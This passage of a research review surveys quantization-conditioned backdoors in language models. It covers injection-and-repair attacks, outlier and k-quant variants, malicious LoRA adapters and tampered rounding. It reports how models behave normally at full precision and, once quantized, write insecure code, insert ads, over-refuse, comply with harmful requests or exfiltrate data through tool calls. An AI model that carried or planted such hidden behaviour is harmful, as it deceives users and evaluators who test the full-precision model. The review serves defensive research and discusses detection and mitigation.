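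Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, strengthened the injection. Ordinary fine-tuning only makes the harmful answer more likely. Their version also pushes it away from the benign answer to the same prompt. Apart from some weighting constants, it minimises

max(0, ℓ_harm − ℓ_benign + m) + λ · ℓ_harm²

where ℓ_harm and ℓ_benign are the model's errors on the two answers, each low when the model considers that answer likely. The first term falls to zero once the harmful answer leads by the margin m. The second keeps making the harmful answer more likely in absolute terms. For the repair, Song and colleagues swap the two answers and add the projection.

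On Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the quantized versions inserted the advertisement in 69–76% of answers, compared with 23–25% for the 2024 method in the same test. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 18–25% under the older method to 63–73%, and compliance with harmful requests rose from 82–89% to 94–96%. At full precision the attacked model inserted no advertisements, refused no harmless requests and complied with 2.5% of harmful ones, slightly fewer than the original model. The rates were about the same in bfloat16, the format in which developers now release most models.

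An experiment on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B supports the view that the injection matters most. The quantized models inserted the advertisement in 27–45% of answers when the injection used only the second term, and in 76–83% when it used both. With both, it made little difference which terms the repair used. The attack failed completely when the injection used only the first term, probably because that term can reach zero while the model still assigns both answers a low probability.

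The comparison with earlier methods needs some caution because Song and colleagues ran the older attacks themselves, and the 2024 method had done far better on Gemma-2b than it did here on Llama-3.2-3B. They also treated any answer without a stock refusal phrase such as "I am sorry" as harmful compliance, so useless or garbled answers can count as successes.

### What later fine-tuning does to the backdoor

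Users often fine-tune a downloaded model before they quantize it. Fine-tuning can move weights out of the attacker's intervals and so change their codes. In the 2021 experiments, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a whole backdoored ResNet18 on a small part of its training data, and the backdoor's success rate at 8 bits fell to 11%, about the level of chance. They also took a classifier they had built to fail after quantization and retrained only its last layer for a new task. It still failed, with an accuracy of about 74% at full precision and 20–24% once quantized.

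Dong and colleagues tried to make the backdoor survive a user's later fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the same starting model once on harmless examples and once on harmful ones, and compared how much each weight moved. Their attack changes only the weights that moved much more in the harmful run, on the theory that harmless fine-tuning will mostly leave those weights unchanged.

The theory is partly right. The table shows how often a quantized InternLM2-Chat-1.8b complied with harmful requests after increasing amounts of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions. One epoch is one pass through the data.

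| Attack | Before | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs | 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 method | 94% | 44% | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| Q-Misalign | 92% | 78% | 24% | 23% | 11% |

Q-Misalign considerably slows the loss of the backdoor during the first epoch of fine-tuning, but almost none of the backdoor remains by the fifth. In a separate test on Gemma-1.1-2b, a fine-tuned model complied with 53–56% of harmful requests after quantization, compared with 13–15% under the 2024 method. Light fine-tuning may therefore leave much of a durable backdoor in place, while heavier fine-tuning removes most of it. Many users quantize a model exactly as they downloaded it, so fine-tuning doesn't protect them.

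### Reversed translations and political framing

Dardini and colleagues used the three-step method to plant the friend-and-foe swap described earlier. They used two translation models, NLLB-200 and M2M100, whose design differs from that of chat models, and tested them by having them translate English military messages into Ukrainian. At full precision, the repaired models made no swaps. After quantization with LLM.int8(), NLLB-200 swapped 56.0% of the relevant terms and M2M100 swapped 83.3%. With NF4, the rates were 82.3% for NLLB-200 and 85.0% for M2M100.

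The transfer experiment in the previous section also included an 8-bit attack on NLLB-200, where the rate was 84.0% instead of 56.0%. Because two attacks on the same model differed this much, small differences between quantizers or models mean little.

A language model generated the messages from templates, with a small vocabulary for friend and enemy, and another model translated them. Dardini and colleagues acknowledge that such regular text may make the swap easier to learn than real radio traffic would. Translation quality also fell after quantization. On BLEU, a standard score for overlap with a reference translation, NLLB-200 dropped from 22.9 at full precision to about 17. M2M100 dropped from 33.4 to 27.1 at 8 bits but only to 31.3 under NF4.

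The other experiment concerned political summaries. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which have about a billion weights each, learned a right-leaning style during the injection and a left-leaning one during the repair. A separate classifier then rated their summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. Quantization moved Llama's ratings to the right by 0.29 under LLM.int8() and 0.33 under NF4, and Gemma's by 0.22 and 0.24. Part of each shift comes from the repair, which pushed the full-precision model to the left, so the shift from a neutral model could be much smaller.

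When Dardini and colleagues prepared the two political models for 8 bits and ran them under NF4, the right-leaning tendency disappeared. The NLLB-200 attack carried over better when they repaired less of the model. Leaving the word-representation layers out of the repair raised inversion under an untargeted NF4 quantizer from 46.3% to 71.8%, presumably because more of the malicious model remained. The same change barely helped with M2M100, where inversion rose from 5.5% to 7.3%.

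### Agents that call tools

When Liu and Yan tried earlier methods, most of the broken tool calls were extra calls. After a direct 2024-style attack on Qwen3.5-4B, the NF4 version made about five calls on harmless requests that needed one. They tried to correct this during the repair by training the model to imitate the clean original, but this made no difference because the repair never changes the quantized model.

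So they switched the injection to the low-rank update described earlier and left out the layers that seem to matter most for formatting. The quantized model's score for choosing the right tool then rose from 42% to 94% of the original model's score. It still made an average of 1.8 calls when one was enough, which an attentive operator might notice.

Liu and Yan tested this attack, AgentQ, on six tool-calling models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights. Each had three planted behaviours. A secret phrase made the agent send data to a diagnostic tool, another made it add a marker to an otherwise correct tool call, and the name of a travel company made it recommend that company. At full precision, the attack success rate was zero in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. After quantization, it ranged from 76% to 100% and was above 90% in 12 of the 18.

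Those quantized rates are upper limits because, for each combination, Liu and Yan report the result from the quantizer under which the attack worked best. That quantizer varied among NF4, FP4 and LLM.int8() with no clear pattern. The rates are therefore more useful to a defender who wants to know the worst case than for estimating what a typical user of any one quantizer would face.

In a simulated banking task, the agent read a memo that the attacker controlled and copied a live account value into an outgoing payment. 

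The NF4 version of the agent did this in 20 of 20 attempts for each secret. The full-precision version never did it in 100.

### One set of stored weights served at two precisions

The two-endpoint demonstration mentioned in the background section shows what such an attack might look like in use. Liu and Yan gave the agent three harmless tools and the diagnostic tool that the attacker wanted it to call, and asked it to calculate the return on an investment. At 16 bits, the agent called the investment calculator and stopped. Under NF4, it made the same call, then called the diagnostic tool nine times.

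The request did not contain the secret phrase. Adding it changed nothing under NF4 and only garbled the end of the output at 16 bits. In this test, quantization alone set off the behaviour, even though the same model had produced no false alarms on the benchmark. Liu and Yan attribute the difference to the list of tools, because the diagnostic tool was never available for the harmless benchmark questions, whereas a real operator would offer every tool on every request.

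This makes the backdoor more harmful than the benchmark results suggested, but also easier to find. Anyone who had run the NF4 version with the full list of tools would have seen the extra calls without knowing the phrase. However, the evidence is thin. The researchers repeated each request ten times with randomness switched off, which is close to running it once. In another of their experiments, also on a nine-billion-parameter model, they found no malicious calls in 30 attempts without the phrase.

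### Costs to the attacker and limits of the evidence

The attack needs little computing power. Song and colleagues completed one pass of injection and one of repair on a one-billion-parameter model in just over seven minutes, using eight data-centre graphics processors. Loss of quality is a more serious problem. The table compares scores on general tests of knowledge (MMLU), resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and programming (HumanEval).

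| Model and planted behaviour | Test | Original | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b, insecure code | HumanEval | 20.2 | 23.6 | 19.5–20.9 |
| Phi-2, insecure code | MMLU | 56.8 | 53.8 | 49.2–51.1 |
| Gemma-2b, advertising | MMLU | 41.8 | 36.0 | 32.9–34.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful compliance | TruthfulQA | 51.5 | 45.0 | 34.1–35.1 |

The first three rows come from Egashira and colleagues and the last from Song and colleagues. StarCoder-3b lost nothing a user would notice. Gemma-2b lost almost six points at full precision, but about half of that came from instruction tuning itself, since a harmless version with the same kind of training scored 38.7. The drop for Llama-3.2-3B is larger, and quantization doesn't explain it, because the original model scored at least 50 in all three quantized formats. A user who compared the attacked model with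 the original on this test would have reason to be suspicious.

Most of AgentQ's quantized models scored close to the original on ordinary tasks, but in three of the 18 combinations they kept less than 80% of its score.

All the language models in these experiments are small, with at most nine billion weights. Egashira and colleagues said in 2024 that they lacked the computing resources to try models of around 70 billion. Larger models may well be vulnerable, because the method doesn't depend on size and coordinated rounding has a larger effect in wider layers, but that is a guess until somebody tests it. Most of the experiments also use quantizers whose intervals an attacker can calculate exactly, and adding random noise to the weights before quantization can disrupt the attack.

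### Cases outside the laboratory

The attacks work on public models with standard software, but every known example comes from researchers. None of these studies documents a quantization-conditioned backdoor in a model that someone released to deceive users. Liu and Yan say they are not claiming that any particular public model is poisoned, and they withheld the poisoned models they had built.

The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none exist. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues wrote that model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face had no thorough testing of quantized versions. A user who saw odd behaviour after quantization could also easily attribute it to the loss of precision.

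## Quantizers whose rounding intervals cannot be computed exactly

The attacks described so far require exact rounding intervals, which an attacker can calculate for LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 but not for k-quants or GPTQ. When Egashira and colleagues studied k-quants in 2025, no published attack had worked on these more complex quantizers, and it was unclear whether their complexity protected users.

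### Why k-quants defeat the exact method

A k-quant fits the scale and offset of each sub-block to all of its weights. For the example block, the fitted step was

a = Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ qᵢ² = 3.09 / 15 = 0.206.

Suppose the repair moves the first weight from 0.12 to 0.29, which direct rounding would have allowed. The best step then rises to 3.26/15 = 0.217. The quantized value of the unchanged weight 0.60 goes from 0.618 to 0.652. The boundary between codes 0 and 1 also rises, from 0.103 to 0.109, so an unchanged weight of 0.105 on the same grid would drop from code 1 to code 0. How far one weight can safely move therefore depends on the values of all the others.

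The search for a good scale makes the outcome even harder to predict. In the 4-bit type, the quantizer tries 21 slightly different scales, rounds and refits under each, and keeps the result with the smallest error. A small change in one weight can change which result it keeps. The quantizer then rounds the scales and offsets themselves, using the largest scale and the largest offset in each group of 256 weights, so a change in one sub-block can also affect the others in its group.

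Egashira and colleagues tried the older method on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They froze the largest and smallest weight of each block and computed the other intervals as if the quantizer rounded directly. After the repair, the model showed the planted behaviour, mentioning McDonald's, in 0.1% of answers both at full precision and after 6-bit k-quantization, so the repair had removed it from both versions. With their new method, the rates were 0.2% at full precision and 50.1% after quantization.

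### The rounding error as an approximate interval

The new method lets each weight w move anywhere between w and its quantized value ŵ, instead of computing an exact interval. In the example block, 0.12 and 0.27 both have the quantized value 0.206, so the repair can only raise 0.12 and only lower 0.27, and neither can pass 0.206. Every permitted move brings a weight closer to its quantized value, so the old codes fit the repaired weights better than they fitted the malicious ones.

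Moving weights closer to their quantized values doesn't guarantee the same codes, because another grid may then fit even better. In a small example adapted from the 2025 work, the weights −1 and 1 share the quantized value 0, which is the best single value for the pair by squared error. The repair moves them to −0.2 and 0.4. Both are closer to 0, but the best shared value is now 0.1.

To change the grid as little as possible, the attacker freezes some weights. These include the largest and smallest weight in every sub-block, which set the starting scale, and every weight in the sub-blocks that determine how the quantizer rounds the whole group's scales and offsets. In the 6-bit type, the attacker freezes all 16 weights in one sub-block and two in each of the other 15, or 46 of 256. The remaining 82% can change, compared with 76% to 82% in the other types.

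The table shows how much the freezing matters by giving the percentage of answers in which a quantized Llama-3.1-8B mentioned McDonald's. In the names of k-quant formats, the digit is the number of bits, and a final S, M or L indicates how many layers get more bits.

| Weights the attacker freezes | Q5_K_M | Q6_K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 57.1 |
| Largest and smallest in each sub-block | 3.1 | 65.2 |
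| Sub-blocks that set the shared scales | 32.3 | 65.8 |
| Both | 84.6 | 80.5 |

At 5 bits, the attack hardly works without the freezing. The 6-bit type's grid moves less, probably because that type has no offsets and a simpler fit.

Some codes change even with the freezing. Egashira and colleagues found that about 80% of weights keep their codes as long as the rounded scales and offsets stay the same. When they added random noise within the intervals of Llama-3.1-8B, the share of quantized values that changed ranged from 1.7% at 6 bits to 15.1% at 2 bits. Users therefore run a quantized model that only approximately matches the one the attacker trained, and a repair can weaken the attack, which it cannot do in the exact method.

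The approximate intervals are also only about a third to a quarter as wide as the exact ones. This is roughly the expected ratio, since a weight at a random position in an interval of width s lies s/4 from the centre on average. On Qwen2.5-3B, the average width for k-quants falls from 0.00466 at 2 bits to 0.00030 at 6 bits, nearly halving with each added bit. Even the 6-bit width is greater than the 0.00021 that the same approximation gives for LLM.int8(), where a repair had succeeded.

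### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The main experiments used the same kinds of misbehaviour as the 2024 work. For the quantized models, the next table gives the percentage of code completions that were secure and the percentage of answers that mentioned McDonald's. "One format" means the attacker prepared the model for that row's format alone.

| Format | Secure code, original model | Secure code, one format | Secure code, all nine | McDonald's, one format | McDonald's, all nine |
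|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 47.0 | 19.9 | 23.1 | 48.5 | 25.1 |
| Q3_K_M | 65.7 | 13.5 | 27.3 | 78.1 | 57.9 |
| Q4_K_M | 70.1 | 20.0 | 36.1 | 86.9 | 77.1 |
| Q5_K_M | 72.9 | 17.9 | 32.6 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| Q6_K | 76.3 | 19.0 | 30.8 | 80.5 | 55.9 |

At full precision, the attacked models wrote secure code in 99.7% to 100.0% of completions, compared with 71.5% for the original model, and mentioned McDonald's in fewer than 1% of answers. At 2 bits, the attack causes less of the drop in secure code than it appears to, because ordinary rounding already lowers the original model's rate to 47.0%. At 4 bits and above, quantization alone causes no such drop, so nearly all of it comes from the attack.

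The third behaviour, refusing harmless requests, was weaker. Models prepared for a single format refused 21.7% to 29.3% of requests after quantization and under 2% at full precision.

A test of ability would not have exposed the insecure models. At Q4_K_M, the attacked model solved 36.5% of the HumanEval programming tasks, while the original solved 32.4% in the same format. However, the attack needs a quantized model that still works. An unattacked Qwen2.5-3B scored zero on every ability test at 2 bits, and Egashira and colleagues found it difficult to plant anything in formats that performed so badly, which few people would use anyway.

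### Nine formats at once

To attack several formats at once, the attacker must keep each weight inside all of its intervals. The nine formats use only five k-quant types, so each weight has five intervals. But each approximate interval extends in only one direction from the weight's current value. If one type rounds a weight up and another rounds it down, their intervals share only that value, so the weight can't move.

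On Llama-3.1-8B, this left 4.2% of the weights free, about what chance would produce. If each type were independently and equally likely to round a weight up or down, all five would agree for one weight in 16. About a third of the weights are frozen in at least one type, so about 4% would remain free.

Egashira and colleagues responded by widening the shorter intervals. A weight with a small rounding error is already close to its quantized value, which is probably near the middle of the true interval, so there should be some room on both sides. They let such weights move both ways, up to a limit based on the largest rounding error in the sub-block. For direct rounding with evenly spaced values, they proved that the widened interval never exceeds the exact one. For k-quants there is no such proof, and the widening has a cost:

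| Widening | Weights free to move | Most quantized values changed by noise, any type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Partial | 38.6% | 7.6% |
| Full | 65.3% | 26.7% |

Full widening changed too many quantization codes for the advertising and refusal behaviours to survive, but the insecure-code behaviour survived. A general tendency to write careless code may be less sensitive to damaged weights than a tendency to insert one particular word, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

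The combined attack is weaker than an attack on one format (see the table of results), but it worked to some degree in all nine formats. Q4_K_S was the most resistant to the insecure code attack, and 44.4% of the model's completions in that format were secure, compared with 100.0% at full precision. An attacker can therefore publish one set of weights that targets most of the formats a third party is likely to convert them to.

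### Harmful requests after 4-bit conversion

The same method can undo safety training. Egashira and colleagues applied it to four small chat models, targeting Q4_K_M quantization, and gave the models 300 harmful instructions. A judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and ratings of 4 and 5 counted as successes. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, Q4_K_M |
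|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.0 | 4.3 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.7 | 14.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.0 | 8.0 | 93.7 |

At full precision, both attacked Llama models were safer than the originals, so someone comparing them on safety would have preferred the attacked versions. General knowledge barely changed. Qwen2.5-3B scored 66.1 on MMLU before the attack and 64.8 after the attack and 4-bit conversion.

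### Why GPTQ is harder

GPTQ works on a layer's outputs, as Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues explained in *GPTQ* (2022). For a layer with weights W, it looks for quantized weights Ŵ that make

‖WX − ŴX‖²

small, where X holds the layer's inputs on the calibration text. GPTQ goes through each row of weights in order. After rounding one weight, it changes the weights it has not yet rounded so that they compensate for the error:

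δ = −(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq · (H⁻¹)_:,q

Here w_q is the weight being rounded, quant(w_q) is its rounded value, and δ is the change made to the weights not yet rounded. The matrix H = 2XXᵀ measures how the inputs vary together. If two inputs usually rise and fall together, adjusting the weight on one can offset the rounding error in the weight on the other.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs that are almost always equal, with weights of 0.12 and 0.27, and the quantization step is 0.20. GPTQ rounds the first weight up to 0.20, which is 0.08 too high, so it lowers the second from 0.27 to about 0.19, which also rounds to 0.20. If the repair had moved the first weight to 0.24, it would still round to 0.20, but that would be 0.04 too low. GPTQ would then raise the second weight to about 0.31, which rounds to 0.40. The second weight's code would change even though the repair never touched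 that weight and kept the first one inside its interval.

GPTQ poses a different difficulty from k-quants because, in its original form, it fixes the grid first and then adjusts the weights, whereas a k-quant adjusts the grid and leaves the weights alone. In a row of several thousand weights, a weight's code can depend on all the rounding errors before it. It also depends on the calibration text, which the attacker doesn't control.

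AWQ uses calibration data too, but in a way that interferes less with the attack. According to *QDA* (2026), a paper on automating the design of quantizers, AWQ scales up the groups of weights that are multiplied by large inputs, so that rounding damages them less. It then rounds each weight separately on a fixed grid, so each weight has its own rounding interval again, provided that the repair doesn't change the scaling factors much.

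### Mixed results on GPTQ, HQQ and AWQ

Egashira and colleagues tested their approximate intervals on GPTQ and on HQQ, which optimises on the weights without calibration data. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4 bits and made no changes for either quantizer. The figures are again percentages.

| Quantizer | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, quantized | McDonald's, full precision | McDonald's, quantized |
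|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF k-quant | 89.2 | 12.5 | 0.3 | 40.2 |
| HQQ | 88.4 | 13.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| GPTQ | 96.0 | 42.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The insecure-code attack worked as well on HQQ as on a k-quant, and it still produced a gap of 53 percentage points on GPTQ. The advertising attack failed on both HQQ and GPTQ. Full widening showed the same pattern, with changes to the quantization codes removing the advertising but not the insecure code.

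Liu and Yan ran a small test of AgentQ, their attack on tool-calling agents, on the two calibration-based quantizers. The attack success rate was 87% under AWQ and zero under GPTQ. The malicious behaviour remained when they applied GPTQ to the model before its repair, so GPTQ doesn't remove this kind of backdoor by itself. The attack fails under GPTQ because the repair changes the weights, and GPTQ then produces different codes.

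The two GPTQ results are compatible if the attack's success depends on the kind of behaviour it targets. An agent has to produce one specific tool call, which is more like inserting a particular word than writing careless code. But the experiments used different models and different intervals, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Liu and Yan attribute the success under AWQ to the fact that AWQ rounds each weight separately. That can't be the whole explanation, because the repair in their adaptation of the 2024 method relies on the same kind of interval, yet the adaptation reached only 26% under AWQ. The adaptation also damaged the model's ability to use tools, which may have reduced the rate.

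### Outliers that erase their neighbours

The attack in *Widening the Gap* (Xiaohua Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, May 2026) works consistently on AWQ, GPTQ and I-quants without needing a rounding interval for each weight. It relies on outliers, very large weights that make the other weights in their blocks round to zero.

For direct rounding, the required size is easy to work out. Suppose the largest weight in a block is M, and the quantizer has k evenly spaced values on each side of zero. The step is M/k, and a weight rounds to zero when it is less than half a step from zero:

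|w| < M / (2k).

A 4-bit table with seven values on each side of zero rounds every weight smaller than M/14 to zero, while an 8-bit table with 127 values on each side does this only to weights smaller than M/254. By this calculation, an outlier has to be about 18 times as large at 8 bits to zero out the same weights, which suggests that low-bit formats are easier to attack.

In principle, the attacker can use the erased weights to suppress the malicious behaviour at full precision, so that it appears once quantization sets them to zero. Quantization then works much like pruning, which activated the backdoor in the image classifier that Evans and Tanner examined. The outlier must also do no visible harm at full precision.

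This approach doesn't require the attacker to know exactly which step the quantizer will choose. In the earlier example, a largest weight of 3.00 gave a step of 1.00 and erased the other three weights, but any step above 0.90 would have erased them. A fitted scale may even help the attacker, because several k-quant types multiply each squared error by the square of the weight. An error in an outlier ten times as large as its neighbours therefore counts a hundred times as much in the fit as an equal error in one of them.

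Attackers who use outliers only need to predict which weights will disappear, whereas earlier attackers first built a malicious model and then had to preserve its codes through the repair. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) therefore treats this as a separate class of attack that doesn't use projected gradient descent, and finds that most existing defences fail against it.

Liu and Yan describe GPTQ's error feedback as a genuine boundary for attacks that compute an interval for each weight. That still seems right, but *Widening the Gap* shows that an attacker can succeed without such intervals. There is now little support for the hope, reasonable in 2025, that a more complex quantizer would be safe, at least against narrow behaviours such as advertising.

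### Transfer between quantizers

Dardini and colleagues measured what happens when an attacker guesses the user's quantizer wrong. They prepared models for LLM.int8(), ran them under other quantizers and calculated a transfer ratio,

T = A(q_d) / A(q_a),

where A is the strength of the attack, q_a is the quantizer the attacker prepared for, and q_d is the one the user runs. For the two translation models, A is the percentage of friend-and-foe terms that the model swapped.

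| Model | Terms swapped under LLM.int8() | T under NF4 | T under FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 84.0% | 0.552 | 0.061 |
| M2M100 | 86.4% | 0.063 | 0.072 |

At 8 bits, the attack was about equally strong on NLLB-200 and M2M100. Under NF4, it kept 55% of its strength on NLLB-200 but only 6% on M2M100. The number of bits can't explain the difference, since both models used the same 4-bit quantizer.

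M2M100's low ratio may partly reflect poor translation overall. Under NF4, it scored only 8.6 BLEU, while NLLB-200 scored 35.4, and a model that translates so badly will get many terms wrong without swapping friend and foe. Dardini and colleagues also list a fourth quantizer, INT4, but its ratios match those for FP4 to three decimals on every model. The two labels may well refer to the same rounding, in which case the experiment compared two 4-bit quantizers instead of three.

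The ratio can mislead when the neutral value isn't zero. For the political models, A measures how strongly the model favours right-leaning over left-leaning text, and 1 is neutral. Llama-3.2-1B scored 1.288 under LLM.int8() and 0.877 under NF4. The NF4 score is on the left-leaning side of neutral, yet the ratio of 0.68 suggests that two-thirds of the attack survived. Dardini and colleagues therefore subtract 1 from both scores before dividing and count negative results as zero. On this corrected measure, none of the attack survived under NF4 in either political model. Under FP4, Gemma-3-1B kept about 8% of it and Llama-3.2-1B kept none.

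It remains unclear why the attack transfers to some combinations and not to others. The repaired model is the malicious one plus a fairly small correction, and an untargeted quantizer shifts both by much more. The NF4 shift was about 36 times the size of the correction in NLLB-200 and about 13 times in M2M100. A shift that is larger relative to the correction may be more likely to disrupt it and bring back the malicious behaviour. When the researchers left the word-representation layers out of NLLB-200's repair, the ratio rose to 61 and the attack transferred better. The same change raised the ratio for M2M100 to 20 but barely helped the attack.

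In NLLB-200, NF4 shifted the weights in a direction almost perpendicular to the repair, so it did not just push them back to where they had been. Dardini and colleagues conclude that changing the quantizer is at most a partial defence, and that how well it works depends on the model.

An attacker avoids much of this uncertainty by preparing the model for several quantizers together. When Liu and Yan prepared an agent for only one of NF4, FP4 and LLM.int8(), the backdoor worked only under that quantizer.

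## Attacks through an adapter or a tampered quantizer

In the attacks described so far, the attacker alters the full-precision weights before publishing them. An attacker can also leave a trusted base model untouched and instead supply an adapter (a small add-on that specialises the base for a task) or a tampered copy of the program that quantizes the model.

### An adapter that exploits ordinary rounding

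A low-rank adapter holds the update ΔW = BA in a separate file, so a user can download it and run it on a base model they already have. If the user quantizes the base and leaves the adapter alone, each layer multiplies its input x by

Q(W) + ΔW = W + δ + ΔW.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, built an adapter, QHijack-LoRA, that behaves well on the original public base model and badly once an honest quantizer has shifted the base's weights by δ. The attacker doesn't control δ, but anyone can compute it by quantizing the base, so the attacker can train the adapter to exploit it.

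Within one layer, the adapter adds the same BAx to the output whether or not δ is present. But δ changes the input to later layers, so the adapters there can produce different outputs. Suppose δ shifts 100 internal values by 0.02 each, some up and some down. If the adapter in the next layer gives a weight of 0.5 to each value that went up and −0.5 to each value that went down, the shifts add up to 1.0 in favour of the attacker's answer. A correct answer that led by 0.8 at full precision would then trail by 0.2.

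The training covers four cases:

| Base model | Inputs the attacker targets | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | correct answer | correct answer |
| Quantized | attacker's answer | correct answer |

The targeted inputs are identical in both rows, so the adapter can meet both requirements only if its effect depends on whether the base model is quantized. When Li and colleagues dropped the full-precision requirement for targeted inputs in one test, the attack success rate at full precision rose from 1.3% to 99.7%.

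### Attacking without knowing the victim's quantizer

The attacker knows the base model but not how the victim will quantize it. Li and colleagues therefore trained each adapter against five 4-bit quantizers at once: NF4, FP4, AWQ, GPTQ and plain rounding to evenly spaced values. For the last three, whose results depend on settings or calibration data, they also trained on artificial shifts of the form

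δ′ = ‖δ‖ · (c · u + √(1 − c²) · v),

where u is the direction of the real shift, v is a random direction perpendicular to it, and c sets how similar the two shifts are. The artificial shift is as large as the real one but points somewhat elsewhere, so the adapter can't rely on the exact details of one configuration.

The tests covered three adapters, each of which makes one short decision that other software acts on. On Llama-3.1-8B, a content filter labels unsafe requests about a chosen subject as safe. On Mistral-7B, a classifier of financial text labels negative items as neutral. On Qwen3-4B, a tool-calling adapter replaces one function with another. The attacks target inputs by their subject, so they need no secret phrase. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

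| Adapter | Full precision | NF4 | FP4 | Plain rounding | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 7.3 | 70.7 | 91.7 | 72.7 | 94.0 | 47.7 |
| Financial text | 1.3 | 99.7 | 100 | 94.3 | 98.7 | 100 |
| Function calling | 0 | 96.8 | 88.0 | 97.6 | 92.8 | 96.8 |

The content filter's 7.3% at full precision is due to ordinary mistakes, since the benign adapter it came from scored the same. Benign adapters gave the attacker's answer on at most 10% of these inputs under any of the five quantizers.

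Liu and Yan's attack on tool-calling agents failed against GPTQ, which rounded weights that their repair had changed. GPTQ is less of an obstacle to an attack through an adapter, because the base weights stay the same and the attacker can run GPTQ on them in advance. The attacker is then uncertain only about the victim's calibration text. Li and colleagues measured its effect by testing the trained adapters on base models quantized with settings or calibration samples not used in training.

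| Adapter | Plain rounding, new block sizes | AWQ, new calibration text | GPTQ, new calibration text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 31.7–46.3 | 94.0–94.3 | 24.7–53.3 |
| Financial text | 39.0–78.7 | 98.7–99.7 | 46.3–80.0 |
| Function calling | 88.8–96.0 | 85.6–89.6 | 32.8–65.6 |

The attack held up best with AWQ, whose shift changes direction least from one calibration sample to the next. Much of the attack's success elsewhere came from the artificial shifts. Without them, the financial adapter's average success rate under new configurations fell from 74.8% to 43.2%, while its rate under the known ones barely changed. All the calibration samples came from one public collection of web text, so the attack might be weaker if the victim calibrates on very different data.

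The adapters also worked with quantizers that were not used in training. In six tests with three 4-bit methods (GGUF's Q4_K_M, HQQ and AutoRound), the success rate was between 40% and 78%. Under LLM.int8() it was only 12% to 16%, compared with 0% to 7% for the benign adapters. This would be expected if the attack depends on the size of the shift, which is much smaller at 8 bits.

Some users merge an adapter into the base model before quantizing, which gives Q(W + ΔW). This changes δ, and the average attack success rate fell to between 43% and 63%. Merging isn't a reliable defence, though. It cut the function-calling attack's success rate to 1.6% under AWQ but left it at 98.4% under plain rounding.

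The attack sometimes affects inputs the attacker did not target. Under plain rounding, the function-calling adapter output the attacker's function on 14% of requests that called for a different one, and its score on ordinary requests fell from 98.8 to 84.9. An operator might well notice these errors. All three adapters output one of a limited set of answers, so it is unclear whether the method could control free text, where the attacker has to steer many words instead of one label.

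### What there is to compare with an adapter

An adapter is already a weight delta, so the user has ΔW exactly, without having to subtract a base model or allow for rounding noise, and can confirm with a checksum that the base is genuine. But an attacked adapter's ΔW looks ordinary. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector for conventional backdoors that computes five statistics of an adapter's weights and compares them with those of known benign adapters. Li and colleagues didn't run this detector, but they measured two of its statistics, the overall size of the update and its largest singular value (the most it can stretch any input). Neither differed by more than 1% between the attacked and benign adapters.

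Much of that similarity arises because each attacked adapter started as a copy of a published benign one. A defender who identified the original could subtract it and isolate the attacker's changes. An attacker could prevent this by starting from an adapter that nobody else has.

Subtracting the base weights from the quantized combination doesn't expose the backdoor either. The difference is ΔW + δ, an ordinary-looking adapter update plus a normal rounding shift, and the harm comes from how the two interact. The defender therefore has to quantize the base exactly as in deployment, attach the adapter and test the combination.

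Li and colleagues propose a paired test for this. The defender runs the same labelled inputs through the adapter on the full-precision base and on the quantized one, groups them by correct answer, and computes for each group

H = (inputs answered correctly at full precision and wrongly after quantization) / (all inputs in the group).

If H exceeds a set tolerance in any group, the defender rejects the combination. With 60 inputs per group, the test rejected the attacked adapter in every trial for 14 of the 15 combinations of adapter and quantizer, and in 99% of trials for the other. It wrongly rejected benign adapters only under AWQ, in 4% of trials for financial text and 1% for function calling.

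These rates apply only when the test inputs include what the attacker targets. The tolerance was 12.5% for the content filter and 50% for the other two, so an attacker who targeted a small enough part of a group could stay below the tolerance. A defender who finds a problem can retrain the adapter on the quantized base. With at most 256 trusted examples, this reduced average attack success to 6% or less, while deleting the smallest 30% of the adapter's entries left average attack success at 68% or more.

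### Rounding direction as a hidden channel

The standard threat model assumes that the quantizer has not been tampered with. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*. In their attack, QuRA, the victim gives a clean model and some calibration data to a quantization service or library that contains the attacker's code. The code changes only whether weights are rounded up or down.

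With evenly spaced values and step s, a quantized weight is

ŵ = s · (⌊w/s⌋ + r),

where ⌊w/s⌋ is w/s rounded down and r is 0 or 1. Ordinary rounding picks the r that gives the nearer value. In the example block from earlier, the step was 0.20 and the weight 0.12 rounded up to 0.20. A tampered quantizer could round it down to 0 instead. Either result is an allowed value less than one step from the original, and honest quantizers such as GPTQ also send some weights to the farther value when this preserves a layer's output.

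Each weight thus gives the attacker one yes-or-no choice, and a model has millions or billions of weights. If the earlier neuron, with 100 inputs, a step of 0.1 and a threshold of 7, instead has weights of 0.04, its sum is 4 at full precision and 0 after ordinary rounding. If the tampered quantizer rounds 71 of the weights up, the sum is 7.1 and the neuron fires.

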